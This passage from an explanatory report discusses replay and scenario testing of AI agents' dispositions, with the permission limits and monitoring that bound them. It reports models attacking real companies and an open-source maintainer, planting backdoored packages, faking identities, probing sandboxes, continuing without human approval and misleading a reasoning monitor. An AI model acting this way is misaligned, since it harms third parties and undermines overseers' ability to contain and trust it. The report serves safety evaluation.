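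Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different information. In another of the misconfigured tests, it had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In replays, it acted against the real company's system 69% of the time. A registration record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, with nearly all of the remaining access read-only, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Testing only evidence that the company was real would have missed these two effects.

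A third model, an unreleased internal one from Anthropic, stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of a good disposition.

How bad this is depends on whether the model's decisions are independent. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would stop somewhere in the next 200 actions would be:

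$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{20} \approx 0.68$$

If one decision to continue makes the next one more likely, the model might never stop. Anthropic raises both possibilities and doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic changed the same model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then abandoned the task in every replay that began at the point where its original target went offline. A company can add such an instruction without knowing much about the model's dispositions.

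### Replaying the July attack

On 23 October, Anthropic published a similar analysis of the attack on the open-source project. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning made a large difference if it came early enough. When Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to say that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic again attributed this to momentum, because the model's progress notes described the plan as already approved.

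AISI's replays of the same run were less encouraging. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider did not make the attacks less frequent. The two teams ran separate experiments, and their results may differ because the warnings were worded differently or came at different stages of the attack. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on a warning that arrives late.

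The 83% is the rate from one point in one transcript, and Anthropic chose a point just before the harm. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and most of those actions were milder. Neither figure is the chance that the model would attack a third party during routine work such as sorting a company's mail.

Anthropic's September assessment lists other weaknesses of replays. The restarted transcript may already contain harmful behaviour, which the model then continues. Another model invents the replies to the tested model's tool calls. When Anthropic replays one model's transcript with a different model, the second model starts from decisions it might never have made. Anthropic also relied on models to grade the results and could not check all the grades by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

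### Building the situation again

Anthropic also built new simulated scenarios and ran each model from the start, so that no model continued from an existing transcript. In one, a model could complete a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted targets, and Anthropic counted the runs in which it did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting a backdoored package. In another, the model could not complete its coding task without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

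| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the fall from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a real improvement on Mythos 5, but three older models also scored below 30%, so the first column looks more like one bad model than a steady trend. The second column does show newer models doing better. (Anthropic's text calls Mythos 5 the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, though its own chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.)

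The columns also rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary but took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. Opus 5 was similarly inconsistent in the replays. It held back every time at the decisive point of the PyPI transcript but almost never at the decisive point of the internal model's transcript. How well a model behaves depends on the situation, so a company can't sum it up in a single number.

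The absolute rates are probably too high, because the program that ran the scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about interpreting this, because the models may have behaved worse than they would towards real people, but Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation.

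### How training changes dispositions

An agent's dispositions depend on its training, and a developer may change them without noticing. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included tasks designed to teach the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so that version became Mythos 5. Evaluations at the time showed only a small difference between the two, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake.

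Anthropic has also tested the opposite change. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real training tasks that rewarded cheating or could be made to do so. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, an Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat in this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so in any run.

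A company that buys an agent can't see these decisions and has no say in them. It can limit the agent's logins and check that the limits work, but it depends on the developer, and on whichever outsiders the developer allows to test the model, to make sure the agent's dispositions are safe. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* shows that even a government institute isn't guaranteed such access.

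### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Different tests can also give opposite results. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model to attack the targets, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

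OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings, although the system card describes them. Those findings include fake identities and cases in which Astra asked for permission, received no human approval and sometimes continued anyway. The complaint is fair, though Socket has an interest in the subject because it sells protection against supply-chain attacks.

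Both results could be correct. OpenAI tested tasks like those its staff give a coding agent every day, while AISI tested a situation in which an attack was a tempting way to reach the goal. Suppose one task in 10,000 resembles AISI's situation. A million tasks would then include 100 such cases, and at AISI's rates Astra would attack in about 29 of them and Sol in about six. Astra could therefore behave better than Sol on almost every ordinary task and still cause more attacks. Astra's greater skill may also account for part of the gap, because AISI's figures count completed attacks.

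The measured rate of misbehaviour also depends on how it is defined. In July, AISI counted how often models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time and that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. That is twice Sol's rate in the supply-chain simulations, but the two figures measure different things.

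### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose the company tests its agent on 300 invoices and it never misleads Bob. If the agent's true rate of misleading him were 1%, the chance of getting 300 clean results would be:

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If the agent passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, it would make about 100 errors in handling 10,000 invoices. In general, $n$ tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about $3/n$, so the company would need about 30,000 such tests to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

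This affects how to interpret the zeros in Anthropic's results. The error bar on the cheating model's 38% figure runs from roughly 26% to 52%, which suggests about 50 runs. If the ordinary models also had about 50 runs each, a model that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face in those runs might still attack it up to 6% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A stranger who wants a false invoice paid will look for wording that works and then keep using it. A 1% rate on ordinary invoices offers little protection against that stranger. The test results apply only to the model tested, so the company has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor replaces the model.

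Anthropic's testing before the incidents missed the conditions that mattered, because it had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no permitted solution. Running the existing exercises more times would not have helped. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

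Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, according to tools that examine a model's internal state, Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so. If we discarded that share of 300 clean results, 213 would remain, and the failure rate they could not rule out would rise from 1% to 1.4%. That correction is small, but it would grow quickly with the share of suspected tests, and at 99% only three results would remain.

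A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias results either way. A model that thinks somebody is watching may behave better, while one that thinks nothing is real may behave worse, as in the simulated hacking exercises. AISI has built test environments that imitate a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and found that models considered whether they were being tested much less often there. More realism helps, but AISI's July test was realistic because it had a real internet connection.

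### What AISI and Anthropic conclude

After its incident, AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Evaluators should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and should limit in advance how far it can get. AISI cautions that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. That uncertainty supports its advice, because a limit on what the agent can reach works even if nobody knows how often the behaviour occurs.

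Anthropic accepts most of this. It believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also admits in its August post that it had been relying largely on the environment's configuration as its only defence. It now asks its testing partners to provide no internet access by default and to check the isolation before every test.

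But Anthropic also holds that infrastructure is one layer among several and that Claude should behave properly when the others fail. The incidents are a good argument for this, because someone had tried to isolate the environments and configured them wrongly. A model that stopped when it found itself on the real internet would have made the mistake harmless, but Mythos 5's stopping rates were only 2% and 5%.

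The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since both organisations have tightened containment and neither proposes doing without well-behaved models. OpenAI differs in emphasis, calling alignment its "primary lever" for prevention while also extending its monitoring. None of the three organisations concludes that permissions don't matter.

Isolation is also much easier to recommend for a test than for an office. An exercise in a simulated network doesn't need real strangers, so cutting the connection only makes it somewhat less realistic. The company's agent exists to read strangers' mail and write to Bob, and no restriction on its access can block the misleading messages without also blocking useful ones. The dispositions argument is strongest in this case.

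Monitoring is a partial alternative, but it can also depend on the agent's dispositions. In the PyPI case, the model's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI similarly found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. A monitor that judges only actions can't be misled by the reasoning, but it may not be able to tell an honest email to Bob from a misleading one.

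The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It would rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and permission that someone has to renew. Anthropic's experience supports this, since the most worrying behaviour appeared only when staff began using Mythos Preview internally, after an initial 24-hour review. For the company, this would mean starting the agent on small invoices and raising the limit as it built up a record.

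### How limits reduce the testing needed

Limits on permissions also determine how good the agent's dispositions have to be. The limit on Bob's login allows at most 240 payments a year for unmatched invoices, each of up to $1,000. Suppose the agent's failure rate is 1%, the most that 300 clean tests leave open, and that Bob believes it every time. The company would then expect to lose up to 2.4 payments a year:

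$$240 \times 0.01 \times \$1{,}000 = \$2{,}400$$

Without the limit, a single false invoice could take the $2 million in the account. The expected loss would stay at $2,400 a year only if the agent misled Bob on no more than one invoice in 200,000, and the company would need about 600,000 tests without a failure to be confident of that. The limit reduces the necessary testing by a factor of 2,000, the ratio of the largest possible payment without the limit to the largest with it.

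A company could run 300 realistic tests in a week or two, but it could hardly write 600,000 that still resembled its real mail. When the agent proposes code, however, one merged change can reach every customer, and nobody knows how to cap the harm at a thousand dollars. The reviewer therefore needs much better evidence about the agent's dispositions than Bob does, or a way to check the code that doesn't depend on those dispositions.
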